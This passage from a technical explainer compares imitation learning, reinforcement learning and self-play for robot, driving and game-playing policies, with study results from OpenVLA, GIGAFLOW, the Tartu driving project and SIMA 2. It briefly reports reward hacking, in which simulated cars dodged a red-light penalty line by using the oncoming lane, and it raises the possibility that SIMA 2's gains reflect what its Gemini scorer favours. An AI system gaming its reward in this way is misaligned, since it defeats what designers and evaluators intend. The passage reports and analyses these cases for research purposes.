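Methods differ in how they use these takeovers. As Guo and colleagues explain, HG-DAgger and Sirius add them to the training data and retrain, so the policy doesn't improve until retraining finishes. HIL-SERL uses them in reinforcement learning, which also requires the robot to explore by trial and error. Guo and colleagues' own method, the small correction network that doesn't see the large model's action, updates after every episode that includes a takeover, while the operator keeps working.

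On a physical robot that had to insert a plug into a socket, two hours of human data raised π0.5's success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, which was higher than HG-DAgger or HIL-SERL achieved. In simulation, the method added 19 to 36 percentage points for three kinds of model. Outside developers who can't change a model's weights can write the corrections into its prompt instead. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6% on tasks from LIBERO-Plus through changes to its prompt alone.

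These corrections come from the place where the robot will work, so they adapt a policy to a new site after the robot arrives but don't prepare it for the next one. The operator also has to notice a failure and know how to fix it. Guo and colleagues leave the large model unchanged partly because they believe retraining it on large amounts of data for one precise task makes it less general.

### What a reward can teach

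Reinforcement learning needs no expert to name the right action, only a score for the result. Its simplest form resembles behaviour cloning closely:

$$L_{\text{cloning}}=-\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{reward}}=-\sum_t A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$$

The first formula uses the expert's actions, and training makes all of them more likely. The second uses the policy's own actions and weights each one by $A_t$, called the *advantage*. Like the scores Tang and colleagues gave to whole attempts, the advantage is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if worse.

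The driving policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on can be corrected by practice in a simulator. When it meets a pedestrian and the light is off, it drives on and loses points. Eventually it brakes by chance in front of a pedestrian and scores better than expected, so training makes it more likely to brake when a pedestrian is in view. Nobody has to identify the light as a false cue, because waiting for it never raises the score.

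Practice can correct a policy's reliance on a false cue only if following that cue sometimes fails during practice. In the two-bench example, the left camera always goes with the spoon and the right camera with the cup. If practice keeps these pairings, a policy that relies on the camera and one that follows the instruction both earn the full reward every time, so the reward can't distinguish them any better than the demonstrations could. If practice combines cameras and instructions at random, the camera policy succeeds only half the time, and its lower reward gives training a signal to change it.

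### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same robot task

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on one model, OpenVLA. A simulated arm had to pick up a named object and put it on a plate. Training used 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and various object positions.

Liu and colleagues trained the imitation version on up to 64,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. Performance stopped improving at about 16,000, so they used the model trained on that many. The other version started from 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one batch of attempts can change the policy. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Practice took about 42 hours on one graphics processor.

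The table gives average success rates over three random seeds. The last two columns show the drop relative to each version's own score in familiar conditions.

| What changed | Imitation | Reinforcement | Relative drop, imitation | Relative drop, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 29% | 33% |
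| Strong noise over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| Wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| Object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| Plate replaced by another receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 21% | 20% |
| Positions outside the training area | 56.8% | 80.7% | 27% | 14% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

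Liu and colleagues describe the two versions as equally robust to visual changes, and both success rates did fall by similar proportions. The version trained by reinforcement learning still succeeded more often in every visual test. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training made the model robust to visual changes beyond the 16 tables it had seen.

The largest gains came when the arm had to do something different. When a grasp failed or the object moved, the practised policy tried again. The imitation policy carried on as if it were holding the object, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such cases. Neither policy had started from an unusual pose in training, but trial and error had taken the practised policy through a much wider range of arm positions. These results mainly show that practice reduces compounding error, though it also helps in some new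 conditions.

The planner's narrow paths may exaggerate the difference. Demonstrations from people, or with the added noise that Zhang and colleagues recommend, would show more recoveries. Liu and colleagues tested only simulated picking and placing.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated both kinds of training and found the same trends, with some of the practised models scoring 1–2% higher than in the original. The finding is therefore unlikely to be the result of a lucky training run, but the repeat doesn't show whether it holds for other tasks.

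### When practice leaves the shortcut in place

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), π0.5 learned LIBERO's tasks by imitation and then practised them with PPO. The practice rewarded success on the same instructions and scenes as the demonstrations, where a shortcut still worked. Afterwards, the model's score on every test with swapped objects or a changed task was within four percentage points of its score before practice.

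Practice let the model try new movements, but reaching for the usual place presumably still earned the reward. Two other versions, both trained on altered demonstrations and one also with an altered loss, kept an advantage after the same practice. But on the long tasks, practising in the training scenes lowered both versions' success with swapped objects, which is a case of overfitting in reinforcement learning.

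Tang and colleagues' reasoning model also practised in ordinary LIBERO scenes, yet it handled swapped objects much better than π0.5 did. This may be because it had never imitated LIBERO's demonstrations and so had no memorised reach to repeat.

Liu and colleagues' experiment also shows how closely a practised policy can fit its training objects. The policy's success rate fell from 93.8% with the 16 objects it had practised on to 71.4% with nine new ones. Some of the new objects may have been harder to grasp, but the policy had clearly not learned to pick up every object it was shown.

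Practice that helps a policy in one simulator may also do little for its performance in another. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) gave its model reinforcement learning only in SimplerEnv, a simulated set of robot tasks. The model's scores on LIBERO and several other benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. Its success rate with moving objects, which it had never practised with, rose from 25.7% to 26.6%.

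### Self-play on simulated roads

A driving policy can practise through self-play, in which the other drivers are copies of the policy and improve along with it. NOMAD used self-play to adapt a cloned policy to a new city. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a policy without any human driving data.

Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, has eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometres of road in total, which it randomly stretches, skews and mirrors. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map. Each earns reward for reaching its destinations and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random between road users, so some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. Each knows only its own weights,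 so the policy must cope with neighbours whose intentions it can't see.

As training goes on, most of the experience becomes orderly driving in a straight line, the same imbalance that Kieto found in recorded driving. GIGAFLOW therefore discards steps whose advantage is close to zero because everything went as expected, which can be up to 80% of all steps. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

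Such practice would be impossible on real roads. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. They all got through reliably only after 100 billion steps.

#### Tests on other benchmarks

Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. The CARLA result is weaker evidence of generalisation, because GIGAFLOW's maps are variants of CARLA's. nuPlan and Waymax use maps of real places and situations from recorded human driving. Some of these come from places where traffic keeps left, and the mirrored training maps probably helped there.

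The policy had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 situations and 187 in Waymax's 44,097. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that in only five of them, all in Waymax, the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash. Many of the others began with two road users already overlapping, or with a simulated car swerving into the policy's car. The situations last only 8 to 14 seconds, so these results are weak evidence of how the policy would drive on longer journeys.

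In a longer test inside GIGAFLOW, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. But copies of the same policy drove all the other cars, with settings that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training, so the figure doesn't predict how often the policy would crash among people.

#### What the simulator leaves out

The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise, and the shape of the road, rather than camera images. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensors can supply such information. A policy that drives well with it could still fail in a real car if another part of the system overlooks a cyclist. GIGAFLOW therefore does not show whether self-play helps with changes in appearance, which are a large part of what makes a new town unfamiliar.

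Developers have begun to close this gap. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play with rendered images as the input. It uses a method based on DAgger instead of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning from self-play needs billions of steps and a large image-based policy takes a lot of compute to run.

The simulated traffic is another weakness. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for relying entirely on synthetic maps and giving all its road users the same dynamics. *SPACeR* (2025) says that policies trained only to maximise a reward may drive in ways that people don't expect and can't coordinate with. Self-play doesn't always produce strange driving, since GIGAFLOW's policy did better than several imitation-based models on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving, but the reward doesn't require a policy to follow local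 habits.

### A second attempt, in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, then tested them in CARLA. On one standard set of routes, the policies had driving scores of 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW's policy.

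Several things could explain this. The Tartu policies had networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and at most 630 years of practice. Unlike GIGAFLOW, they had not trained on variants of CARLA's maps. They sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn with enough room to finish it, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unfamiliar. If so, this is another case of practice fitting a policy to the map it trained on.

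Other failures came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that touched the line. Some cars learned to drive round the line through the oncoming lane. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. Most of the rest arose because CARLA applies a different rule to cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes. GIGAFLOW's policy rarely ran red lights, although its reward was apparently very similar, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain the difference.

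The policies also ignored many stop signs, because nothing rewarded them for stopping unless another car was coming. In 62% of the 117 violations examined, there was nobody to give way to. In 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

During practice, Sisask and colleagues randomly made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy commanded, and did not give the policy this information. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA, where cars respond differently, and made no meaningful progress.

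### SIMA 2 in ASKA

An agent can practise safely in a commercial video game, but the game rarely provides a score for a task such as "gather the berries". *SIMA 2* describes how Google DeepMind's agent practised in ASKA, a Viking game held out of its earlier training, while other Gemini models did much of the supervision.

In the first experiment, people chose a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks, opening a particular menu or putting out a campfire. A Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent had finished the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of attempts. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

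After several cycles, the agent scored above 50 on every task, up from fewer than a quarter of them at first, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. The Gemini scorer that supplied the training signal also measured the improvement, so some of the rise could reflect behaviour that the scorer rates highly but a person wouldn't. Because the list of tasks was fixed, it is also unclear whether the agent had learned anything beyond them.

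In the second experiment, another Gemini model replaced the list. It looked at the current state of the game and proposed tasks that the agent could probably manage, concentrating on skills where the agent's scores were low. For instance, ASKA's crafting menu was unlike those in the training games, and the agent learned to use it after repeated practice. A person then tested the agent by giving it instructions for working through the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence than the scores because it is clear whether a shelter has been built, though it is only one demonstration.

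In both cases, the SIMA Team tested the agent in the game where it had practised. A third experiment used different settings for practice and testing, generated by Genie 3, a model that creates realistic 3D worlds from a description. The agent practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural landscapes, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks. So practice in one kind of place can improve performance in another, at least when the task is mainly to find something and walk to it.
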